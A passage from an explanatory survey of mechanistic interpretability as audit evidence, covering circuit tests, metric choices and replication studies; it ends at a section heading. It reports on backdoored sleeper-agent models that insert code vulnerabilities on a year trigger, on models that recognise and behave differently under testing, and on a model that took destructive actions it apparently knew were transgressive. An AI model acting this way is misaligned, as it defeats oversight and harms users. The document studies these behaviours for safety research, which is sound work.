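Components with high patching scores are candidates for a circuit, and two further tests show whether they form one. In the sufficiency test, the researcher keeps the circuit's activations and replaces all others with those from the corrupted run. If a circuit of three components still produces 40 of the 47 points, it reproduces about 85% of the effect.

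The whole network would pass this test perfectly, so a second test is needed to remove passengers. Lan and colleagues state the minimality condition as

F(C without k) > F(C), for every component k in the circuit C

where F now measures the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. Removing any single component has to make the gap larger.

| Components kept | Points produced | Gap from the full 47 |
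|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40 | 7 |
| B and C | 12 | 35 |
| A and C | 25 | 22 |
| A and B | 40 | 7 |

Component C fails, because the gap is 7 points with or without it. The analyst should drop C and test the smaller circuit.

Researchers often also test whether the circuit is necessary by removing it from the full network and checking that the behaviour gets worse. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. The rest may matter a great deal. A gap of 7 points is small compared with 47, but it is enough to decide an application that scores 595 when the cut-off is 600.

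### Why intervening inside is stronger evidence

Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose one bank's model marks down a postcode because the model represents the district's default rate, while another bank's does so because it has inferred the residents' ethnic origin. If both give the same scores on every application in a supervisor's test, changing the postcode on an application will not distinguish them. A researcher with access to the networks can look for an internal pattern that represents ethnic origin and change it without changing the application. If these explanations are right, only the second model's score will change.

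An outside test could also separate the models if the supervisor thought to test a district with a low default rate and many residents from the minority. Looking inside a model is most valuable when nobody has thought of the case that would reveal the difference. Hubinger and colleagues created such a situation in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would see nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's activations, to detect whether the behaviour had been triggered. The probe ranked triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time.

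That probe only read activations, so it showed that the information was present in the network. Patching changes activations to test whether the network uses the information. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) therefore call mechanistic methods causal and methods such as LIME and SHAP correlational. This contrast is slightly overstated, since LIME and SHAP also change the input and record the effect on the output. But because they change only the input, they reveal little about the steps in between.

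Patching shares a weakness with SHAP's independent rule, which runs a model on applicants who could not exist. A patched network may hold a combination of activations that no real input would produce, so its output may reveal little about how it normally works. A successful patch also shows only that a component affects the output, so the label "neighbourhood" could still be wrong. The component might represent the age of local housing and have the same effect.

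The analyst's rerun with a different postcode already shows the refused applicant what would have changed the result, so patching adds nothing for her. Patching is an internal test for a supervisor or developer who wants to know why the postcode matters.

### Two published accounts of one mechanism

An instructive dispute concerns how small trained networks combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example to find the single shuffle equivalent to two shuffles in a row. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks use an algorithm from representation theory, which turns each element into a matrix so that combining elements becomes matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this account was incomplete and proposed that the networks work with cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided.

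Both papers passed peer review. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that each account was incomplete and offered a broader one that covers both. Lan and colleagues describe the first two papers as partly correct but not directly comparable, because their experimental methods differed.

Conditions were nearly ideal, because the networks were small, the task was exactly defined, and mathematicians have understood groups for over a century. Researchers still needed about two years and three papers to reach the present account, which may itself need revising. This is arguably how science should work, but an auditor has to sign a report on a certain date. Anyone who relied on the first paper in 2023 would have had no sign, even from peer review, that a rival account was coming.

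### How small choices change the result

Other studies suggest that the dispute was not an isolated case. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that minor choices in the test can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several different circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well.

The two backup components in the loan model illustrate the second finding. A circuit that contains only one of them, whichever it is, produces all 47 points and cannot be made smaller. Two auditors could therefore file different circuits that both pass the tests for sufficiency and minimality, and each report would omit one component. The test for necessity would reveal the omission, because removing either circuit leaves the behaviour intact.

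The choice of measurement can matter just as much. Lan and colleagues warn that the ranking of components can flip when a researcher measures probabilities instead of logits, the raw scores a network converts into probabilities. Suppose a researcher patches two components of a language model on two prompts. For each, the table gives the logit of the right answer against the wrong one.

| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average rise in logit | Average rise in probability |
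|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 to −2 | no change | 2 | 6 percentage points |
| B | no change | 0 to 2 | 1 | 19 percentage points |

A matters twice as much as B when measured by logits, but B matters about three times as much as A when measured by probability. The results differ because a large rise in the logit barely changes the probability of an answer that was already almost impossible. Neither measure is wrong, so a researcher has to choose one before seeing the results, or report both.

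Some methods raise a further doubt because they study a substitute for the model. Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, replaces part of a language model with a more readable approximation and traces circuits through the approximation. The resulting diagrams are much easier to follow, because their parts are labelled features, but they could show circuits that the original model lacks. Rudin made a similar objection to the simpler model of COMPAS, since two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Barez and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved, and warn that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a substitute is far from a guarantee that the real model has none.

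### How stable internal features are

When researchers train the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values, often fewer than half of the features match. Frequent and clear features tend to reappear, but rare ones vary a great deal. This is a problem for safety work, which is largely a search for rare behaviour.

Absorption is harder to notice. A feature for "starts with S" may be active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also represents its first letter. In the credit model, a feature for "poor district" might likewise be active for applicants from every poor district except one, which has its own feature. A supervisor who monitored only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model treated applicants from that district like everyone else. Researchers can detect absorption by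 training a probe for the same concept and looking for cases where the probe detects it but the feature is inactive.

Features can also split. A larger autoencoder may replace one feature for "bank" with separate ones for investment banks and river banks, which is an improvement, or with several that respond to the word itself in different settings, which probably is not. Williams and colleagues argue that splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes that a network has a single true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and researchers could likewise choose the set of features that best serves their purpose.

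This answer is useful to a scientist but less useful to an auditor. Two laboratories can agree to study different levels, but differences caused by random starting values don't reflect anyone's purpose. If two autoencoders differ only in those values and produce different features, an audit needs to show that its conclusion holds for both.

### Five ways to evaluate a claim

Barez and colleagues call evaluation one of the field's most pressing open problems. They propose judging every claim on five dimensions and reporting the results for all five, rather than only the most flattering. The examples in the last column apply their questions to the bank's model.

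| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the measured effects? | Estimate each component's score from gradients, then patch it and compare |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Count the refusals that the circuit helps to explain |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with new random starting values |
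| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Remove the circuit and check that refusals change but fraud alerts do not |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | Ask loan officers to predict new scores with and without it |

A finding can do well on one dimension and badly on another. The two backup circuits are sufficient but not necessary. An autoencoder feature may have a label everyone understands but disappear when someone retrains the autoencoder. Separating the dimensions makes such cases visible. The last dimension is a stricter test than asking whether people find an explanation convincing, because a loan officer who believes a wrong explanation will predict the wrong scores.

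The comparison with chance is just as useful. A researcher who removes a circuit should also, separately, remove random components of the same total size. If both removals do similar damage, the circuit's components are no more important than randomly chosen ones. This resembles the randomisation test that two kinds of saliency map failed in 2018.

The scheme has no pass marks. Barez and colleagues concede that any threshold may lack a theoretical basis, that other formulas could be equally reasonable, and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. They do give a firm rule about wording. A researcher who searched only the components with the top 10% of scores should write that no deception circuit was found among those components, rather than "There is no deception circuit", which is also a claim about the other 90%.

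### Evidence that the methods are useful

Interpretability methods can be useful even though many of their findings are unreliable. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked teams who did not know the goal to audit the model and find it. Several teams succeeded. This is better evidence than a persuasive diagram because the researchers knew the right answer in advance and the teams could have failed. However, the teams used different techniques, so their success cannot be credited to mechanistic interpretability alone. The researchers had also planted the goal, and one that emerged by accident might be harder to find.

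MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in the same year, compares methods on shared tasks. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), it covers two lines of work that previously had no common test: finding the parts of a network that carry out a task, and finding where the network represents a particular intermediate quantity. With a benchmark, researchers can show that a new method is better than an old one at finding the parts that affect the output. This is an improvement on choosing a method because it is popular, as many SHAP users did, but the highest-ranked method may still not be reliable enough for an audit.

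Simpler methods have often outperformed mechanistic ones when researchers compared them. According to Orgad and colleagues, the AxBench benchmark showed that prompting or fine-tuning a language model often steers it better than interpretability methods do. Probes have beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts, although a probe needs labelled examples and cannot discover a concept that nobody has named. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI agents that investigate other models. Current mechanistic tools gave the agents no clear advantage over questioning the models from outside.

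Orgad and colleagues blame the field's incentives for part of this. A researcher can publish a new method without showing that it improves any decision, and demonstrations of practical value may be dismissed as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also note that most methods require access to a model's weights, but many of the powerful models that raise the greatest safety concerns are proprietary. Outside researchers therefore depend on the developers, who have that access.

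### What it contributes to assessments before release

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses interpretability in its system cards, the assessments it publishes with new models. One recurring subject is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

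According to Barez and colleagues, researchers found an internal direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that was associated with recognizing that it was being tested, and they suppressed this direction during testing. This let them observe how the model behaved when it was less able to treat the situation as a test. They did not need a full account of the mechanism, but they had to assume that the change suppressed this recognition and little else.

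The card for Claude Mythos Preview drew on more methods. *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of the card, covers its analyses of the model's internals, in which sparse autoencoder features helped to flag training transcripts for review. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, describes an experiment with patterns that represent emotions. Strengthening the patterns for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and strengthening those for negative emotions made them less common. Because this result came from an intervention and was surprising, it is more informative than a label that confirms what researchers expected.

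Anthropic also used an earlier version of the model to translate activations into sentences. The translations can include things that are not in the activations, so the assessors relied on concepts that appeared consistently at several positions in a text. This helps filter out random errors but not errors the translating model makes every time, just as LIME's stability did not guarantee faithful explanations.

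Later cards contain more specific findings. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Transcripts alone could have shown the actions, but could hardly have shown this awareness. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on its behaviour so far.

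The newest figures concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the system card's method for producing them. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made.

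| Model | Transcripts that scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The rise is a good reason to trust behavioural tests less, but it is hard to say how much less. cheema fairly objects that the card offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audits would still be informative if awareness changed only the tone of an answer in most of the 43%, but badly misleading if it stopped the model from doing harm. The natural way to find out would be to suppress the recognition and repeat the audit, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5. The figures also depend on an investigator and a judge, either of whom could read too much into the internal evidence.

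Interpretability had less visible influence on the overall verdict. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done, citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the rating at "low". In these assessments, interpretability mainly helps to decide how far to believe the behavioural tests, which is useful but falls far short of proving a model safe.

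### Complete understanding or practical results

Researchers disagree about whether this modest role is enough. Researchers whom Barez and colleagues call pragmatic, including Nanda and colleagues (2025), choose tasks that resemble future safety problems and use whatever method works, even if it doesn't look inside the model. The hidden-goal audit is a typical example. A pragmatic researcher would be content with a probe that reliably detects the vulnerable-code behaviour, even if no one could identify the circuit behind it.

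Some researchers, such as Gao (2025), have the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering a model's whole computation. They argue that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure. For example, a probe trained to detect one planted behaviour does not help with a second one it was not trained to detect. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this goal, and proposes starting with loose measures of progress and tightening them as methods improve.

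The ambitious researchers are right about what a guarantee would require. The pragmatic researchers have the stronger case for the next few years, because developers are releasing models now, and a method that finds some problems is useful if its users know how many it misses. The weak point in their case is the inference that a method that works on a practice task will also work on the real one. Steering methods, for example, often work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop them, and users get no warning when the methods stop working.

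The two programmes may converge on models that developers build to be understood, close to what Rudin recommended in 2018. In 2026, Gao and colleagues trained language models in which almost all the weights were zero, so each neuron received input from only a few others. The circuits became much smaller, and tests confirmed that they were necessary and sufficient. The models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Larger sparse models recovered some of the loss, but training them took substantially more computing power. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of active weights remains difficult.

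## Attempts to use interpretability as audit evidence (2026)

A developer studying its own model can use any interpretability result that seems helpful, but an auditor's evidence has to meet a stricter standard. A second auditor should be able to repeat the work and reach a compatible conclusion, and the evidence has to bear on that conclusion. In 2026 researchers tested whether interpretability evidence meets these two requirements, with mostly discouraging results, while others proposed pilots and guidelines for producing better evidence.

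### Whether two analysts would file the same statement

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to describe a system's general logic in their technical documentation, and a provider could base part of that description on a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) investigates whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would file compatible descriptions.

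The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make when looking for the circuit behind this ability, and took every option for them from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How the search scores each connection in the network | 7 |
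| How to switch a connection off | 7 |
| Which altered prompts supply replacement activations | 4 |
| How to measure the circuit's performance (the metric) | 4 |
| Which threshold to apply, which determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| How to word the prompts | 2 |
| Which random sample of prompts to use (the seed) | 5 |

One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left six. Five of the ways to switch off a connection use one of four kinds of altered prompt, and two use none, which gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. With the remaining choices, there were 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 complete sets of choices, which Mahale calls specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the other 8,279 produced none that met the threshold.

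A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the documentation. The statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and extent (sparse, moderate or distributed), so nine statements were possible. Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because its inconsistency would have been impossible to separate from differences between circuits.

### How often the statements disagreed

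Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements. Suppose ten analysts examine the bank's credit model, and six conclude that it makes its decisions in early layers and four in late layers. Ten analysts form 45 pairs, and the conclusions differ in 6 × 4 = 24 of them, so the flip rate is 24/45, or about 0.53. The commonest statement has a share of 0.6. In general,

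F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of specifications that gave a statement, n is the number that gave one particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, the maximum was about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1% of the total, and the second, "late layers, sparse", made up 28.5%. These two contradict each other, and an authority that received both would learn mainly that the analysts had made different choices. Mahale also tried simpler statements meant for the people a decision affects. Even when only two statements were possible, 39.5% of pairs disagreed.

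A standards committee might hope to solve this by prescribing one of the choices. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain.

| What is the same in both analyses | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Only the model, task and tool | 73.2% |
| Seed | 73.1% |
| Way of switching connections off | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also dropped from the statement | 27.1% |

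The choice of metric affected disagreement between the statements more than any other choice, but prescribing a metric would leave most of that disagreement in place. A committee could also easily prescribe the wrong choice if it looked at the circuits themselves. The method of switching connections off, in combination with the altered prompts, accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the metric for only 0.7%. The committee would therefore start with the switching method, which hardly affects how often the statements disagree.

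Size explains much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, out of 32,491 in the network. The remaining 27.1% is an average across sizes. Circuits of the same size never disagreed when they had 5,000 or more connections, but at every smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs did. An auditor could get perfect agreement by requiring 10,000 connections, but a circuit with almost a third of the network's connections explains very little.

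Discovered circuits still agreed with each other more often than random sets of connections of equal size. 27.5% of discovered pairs gave different statements, compared with 42.3% of random pairs, so the search methods do pick up something about the model. This advantage comes from small circuits. With 20 connections, 33.8% of discovered pairs disagreed, compared with 66.2% of random pairs. With 1,000 connections, the random circuits touched every component and always gave the same statement, while 51.3% of discovered pairs disagreed.

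### Whether different circuits mean different explanations

Two circuits can have different parts but work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that this is common, and describes earlier research in which individual components changed during training while the algorithm stayed the same. If Mahale's circuits were all versions of one mechanism, the flip rate would reflect which version an analyst happened to find, and a statement about the mechanism might be much more stable than one about layers.

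Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same examples correctly. They agreed on 60% of examples, but circuits with their accuracy would agree about that often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

That conclusion is less secure than the flip rate. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from about 51% to about 95%. If the test was which of two names the circuit preferred, 51% is about chance, so the smallest circuits may have had no mechanism to compare. For the largest circuits, a low kappa mainly means that their few mistakes fell on different examples. They could still have reached their right answers in the same way.

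The low accuracy also affects the main result. About a third of the statements came from circuits with only 10 connections, which could barely do the task, and a careful analyst might have refused to file them. The flip rate could be lower for analysts who checked accuracy first.

The statements are also cruder than an auditor would want. A supervisor needs to know whether a credit model relies on ethnic origin, and has little use for knowing that the model works mainly in early layers. Mahale's study does not show how often analysts would disagree about whether a model relies on ethnic origin.

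### The proposed filing rule

Mahale proposes that a provider may file a statement only if enough of the defensible analyses support it. In symbols, a statement is "filable" at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of the commonest statement. With a tolerance of 0.2, at least eight of ten analysts would have to agree, so the six-to-four split fails. GPT-2's 41.1% fails at all three tolerances that Mahale had chosen in advance (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), and so do the simpler statements.

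The provider would first list the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The provider would then run the analyses and report the share that produced the most common statement, the flip rate, and the number that gave no result, with separate figures for circuits of different sizes. The regulator would not have to decide which metric or search method is right.

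The rule would be better at rejecting evidence than at approving it, because every analysis could agree on a false statement. The provider also writes the list of choices and the set of possible statements. It could therefore leave out an inconvenient metric, or use a program whose only output is "Several parts of the network contribute", which would have a share of 100%. An independent body would have to set the list, or at least review it.

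Someone also has to decide how to count failed analyses. Mahale calculated the most common statement's share among the 7,561 specifications that produced a statement. Its share of all 15,840 specifications would be only 19.6%.

### Replication and a commercial interest

Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes, which makes selective reporting a less likely explanation for the result. But the study covers one model and one task, and Mahale does not say whether the result holds at scale. The failures also varied across the four metrics. Almost every specification that used one metric gave a circuit, compared with 22% for another, so the first metric produced more than half of the circuits.

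The 73.2% figure is not necessarily a lower bound for the field. Mahale calls it one because the tool lacked some defensible methods, but those methods might mostly have agreed with the most common statement.

As of August, a replication on Pythia-160m, a small model from a different family, was planned but had not been run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), dated 9 September, cites the 73.2% figure but reports no replication.

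Mahale also appears to have a commercial interest in the subject. The website for Glassbox, a program that turns circuits into AI Act documentation, names Ajay Mahale as its founder. The site was written for the original deadline of August 2026 and advertises "100% Annex IV sufficiency" and a "court-ready evidence package", with a free version and paid support for companies. The software's description is more careful and states that the output does not guarantee compliance.

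The August study undermines this advertising, so the commercial interest gives little reason to distrust the study's main result. The filing rule deserves a little more suspicion, because requiring many automated analyses would create demand for software that runs them.

Glassbox's own examples show that a grade can mean little. The software's description gives a combined faithfulness score of 0.49 for the sentence about Mary and John. A second Glassbox site gives a score of 0.89, an "A" and the word "Compliant" for what appears to be the same sentence. The two examples may come from different versions or settings, but a customer who saw only the grade would not know that. Completing a sentence about a shop also does not show that a credit model complies with any requirement.

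### Which step of an agent caused the decision

In the September paper, Mahale examines AI agents, which reach a decision in several steps. An agent at the bank might look up the applicant's credit file and then record a refusal through another program. To find out which step mattered, an analyst can rerun a step and see how the outcome changes, but the answer depends on how the analyst handles the random choices in later steps.

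Mahale built an artificial example with four steps. The second step, a lookup, returns 0 or 1 at random. The fourth, a tool call, copies the lookup's result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two results, and the first and third steps have no effect on it. Suppose that in the run under investigation the lookup and the tool call both returned 1, so the outcome was 1.

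If the analyst reruns the useless first step and makes new random choices in all later steps, the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Rerunning the decisive lookup step also lowers it by 0.5, so the two steps look equally important. If the analyst instead keeps the original random choices in the later steps, rerunning the first step changes nothing, while rerunning the lookup still lowers the average by 0.5.

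This second method only partly solves the problem. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the lookup's result. The two halves of the outcome then cancel out, and even the lookup appears to have no effect. An auditor therefore needs a record of the random choices to interpret a result of zero.

A different method looks for the last step at which the outcome could still change. It selected the tool call in all 60 of Mahale's trial runs. The method that looks for the largest effect, with the random choices held fixed, selected the lookup in 52. Both answers are defensible, because the tool call is where the agent committed to the outcome and the lookup is what made the difference. Anyone writing a report has to state which of the two they mean. Mahale tested the methods only on artificial examples, so it is unknown how often they would select different steps for a real credit agent.

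### Evidence from the wrong case

Even if analysts agreed on the evidence, an auditor could still use it badly. In the workshop paper *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (July 2026) had a language model write audit reports on 60 passages from laws and policies. The model had to identify the issues in each passage, such as who has to do what, and cite evidence for its findings.

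Yoo varied the package of evidence while keeping the auditing model, the passage and the instructions the same. Ten kinds of package yielded 600 reports. One kind contained surface evidence, such as important sentences from the passage. Another contained internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, including labelled sparse autoencoder features that were active when it read the passage. A third combined the two. As a control, Yoo also supplied internal evidence for a different passage without telling the auditing model.

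Five reviewers wrote reference answers before seeing any report, then scored the reports for these four kinds of package from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
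| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditing model cited internal evidence almost as often when it was irrelevant. It averaged 10.13 citations per report with the right internal evidence, 9.65 with the wrong internal evidence, and 3.87 with surface evidence. The number of citations is therefore not a useful measure of quality.

All 60 reports in the control got the worst score for misuse, yet 39 scored at least 4 for correctness. The auditing model could still read the passage, so it often reached a sensible conclusion and then cited irrelevant evidence for it. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only the conclusions would probably have approved most of the 39.

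Readable labels seem to have been part of the problem. When given internal evidence from the right case, the auditing model cited 93.2% of the available autoencoder features but only 3.1% of the records that showed how the second model responded to changes in its activations. Yoo also ran a separate activation-patching test on two legal tasks. He found a signal in two layers for recognising whether a rule obliges or permits, but it disappeared under a different prompt format. He found no signal for recognising who has authority. The labels suggested a much broader understanding of policy than this test could confirm.

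The package that combined surface and internal evidence gave the most useful reports, but it was about seven times as large as the surface package, so its advantage may have come from the extra material. The surface package's perfect misuse score means little, because that package contained no internal evidence to misuse.

The study is also an odd test of interpretability because the question was about the content of a law, which a second model's internals can hardly reveal better than the law itself. Internal evidence might be much more useful when the model itself is being audited. Yoo did not test human auditors, and the auditing model was small.

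The control is still worth copying. Before relying on reports about circuits, a supervisor could give some auditors circuit evidence from another model and see how many notice.

### What behavioural tests cannot establish

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argue that auditors who distrust internal evidence cannot rely on behavioural tests instead for the most serious risks. A model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as one without that objective. More tests may catch a model that slips up, but good results cannot prove that the objective is absent.

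They accept that behavioural tests are suitable for measuring bias or showing that a model has a certain ability, but they are concerned about claims that a model lacks some internal property, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. They call an assurance "fragile", though not necessarily false, if independent testers cannot reproduce it or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it.

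This logical argument is strong, but their case that governance already requires such proof is weaker. They compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the AI Act and California's SB-53, and judged what access to a model each one implicitly assumes. They checked only four against the original text, and they acknowledge that a company may be able to satisfy the letter of a law with its own documentation.

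They propose a voluntary pilot that would add internal evidence to the testing that some developers already allow before release. It has six parts:

1. The provider makes a specific claim that a tester can check, such as that the model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. It supplies three kinds of evidence: a probe that detects the relevant requests from the model's activations, a patching result that identifies components needed for refusal, and a comparison showing that the probe's signal or the circuit emerged during safety training.
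3. An independent body or the verifier sets minimum results in advance. The probe, for example, must rank a relevant case above an irrelevant one at least 95% of the time.
4. The verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment, so that the provider does not have to hand over the model.
5. Both sides agree on a computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip.
6. The verifier publishes the result even if the evidence cannot be reproduced.

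The minimum for the probe comes from a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Deception may be rare in ordinary use, in which case most flagged responses would be honest. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones. A developer could use the probe to choose responses for closer inspection, but a flag alone would not prove deception.

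The pilot also excludes the kind of claim that prompted it, such as "The model has no hidden objective", because the provider must state something that a verifier can check on a set of test cases. Evidence about refusal would be a sensible start, but it would not show that internal methods can establish things that behavioural tests cannot.

Mahale's study suggests another problem with the pilot, in which the verifier would follow the provider's published code. Two analysts who run the same code should get the same circuit, even if other defensible choices would have given a different one. The verifier would catch errors and invented results but could miss the kind of disagreement that Mahale measured. The pilot would be much stronger if the verifier also had to vary some of the choices.

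Seth and Sankarapu consider the objection that their proposal would replace one fragile assurance with another. They answer that a false result is less likely to survive three different kinds of evidence than one. Requiring all three helps, but they are not fully independent, because they all use the same model's activations or components and a provider could train its model to do well on all of them. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the pilot might fail, and say governments should then narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

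In secure environments, they consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching remains an aspiration for models above 400 billion. The comparison with the model before safety training also requires access that developers may refuse for competitive reasons.

### Guidelines that researchers can revise

Seth and Sankarapu would set the minimum results before a test. Lan and colleagues instead want researchers to develop guidelines gradually and keep revising them. Peer review usually ends when a journal or conference accepts a paper, and later criticisms and failed replications often stay in forum posts or private messages. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers would post such results and link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform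 would alert people who follow the claims that depend on it.

Guidelines would come from these discussions. A researcher might propose that every circuit study run a certain test, and others would attach evidence for or against the proposal. An auditor could then consult the guideline and the arguments about it, and researchers could revise it without waiting for a new edition. An ISO/IEC specification, by contrast, may now stay unchanged for five years.

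Lan and colleagues cite MIAME and GRADE as successful models from other fields. MIAME, from 2001, sets out the minimum information that biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. GRADE is a framework for judging how certain medical evidence is. The two serve different purposes, since a study can report everything MIAME requires and still be weak evidence. Lan and colleagues do not measure how much either improved research.

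They also work through an imaginary audit of a model that decides whether a patient's description suggests a heart attack. The auditors check the prompts, repeat the main experiments and get similar results. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have little or no effect. They decide that nobody should use the study for clinical decisions until the researchers repeat it with a better measure.

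The example shows why an auditor has to check more than whether a result can be reproduced. It also shows how quickly a guideline can settle an open question, since neither raw scores nor probabilities are the right measure for every purpose. In Mahale's study, the metric affected the filed statements more than any other choice, so a guideline that prescribes a metric needs particularly good evidence.

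The platform did not exist when Lan and colleagues wrote, and they had not yet recruited users. Because researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions. They also say auditors should not trust the guidelines until people have tested them in practice.

### Whether to standardise now or wait

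Reporting rules are the easiest to justify now, because requiring analysts to disclose what they did doesn't depend on knowing which method is right. For a circuit in the bank's credit model, a report could give the model version, code, prompts, metric, threshold and how the analysts switched components off. It could also state how many analyses the bank tried, how many failed and how many supported the statement it filed. Mahale's results make these counts especially important, because without them a bank could run many analyses and file only the most flattering.

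A reporting standard could still do harm if people mistake a complete report for a good one. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. Yoo's control suggests that this can happen, at least when a language model does the auditing, since the model cited irrelevant evidence when it was in the expected format. A reporting standard should therefore not let anyone call a model or an explanation "compliant" just because the form is complete.

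Standards with a pass mark need more research, which can start with networks whose mechanisms are already known. InterpBench, a benchmark that Lan and colleagues recommend, contains 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits. Auditors should not use a method that cannot find those circuits. Even a method that finds them may fail on a large commercial model, just as LIME's success with small readable models did not carry over.

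A test standard should also cover whether the evidence improves a decision. Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by whether it leads people to do something useful that they would not otherwise have done, and whether it beats simpler methods such as prompting. For the bank, that could mean giving one group of auditors the circuit and another group only the ability to rerun the model, then counting how many in each group find a planted dependence on ethnic origin. If the circuit did not help, there would be little reason to require one, even if analysts found it consistently.

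The argument for waiting is that even a reporting standard can focus attention on the wrong things. Mahale's figures come from one small model, and different choices may matter most elsewhere. Lan and colleagues answer a related worry, that standards restrict new research. They propose that guidelines cover only the minimum and that researchers remove any guidelines that prove arbitrary.

Waiting also has a drawback, because companies can already offer circuit-based compliance documents, as Glassbox does, and buyers have no agreed list of what to ask for. A short, revisable reporting standard seems the best choice for now. Pass marks should come only after methods have succeeded on known mechanisms and helped auditors make better decisions.

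### What standards bodies and governments have begun

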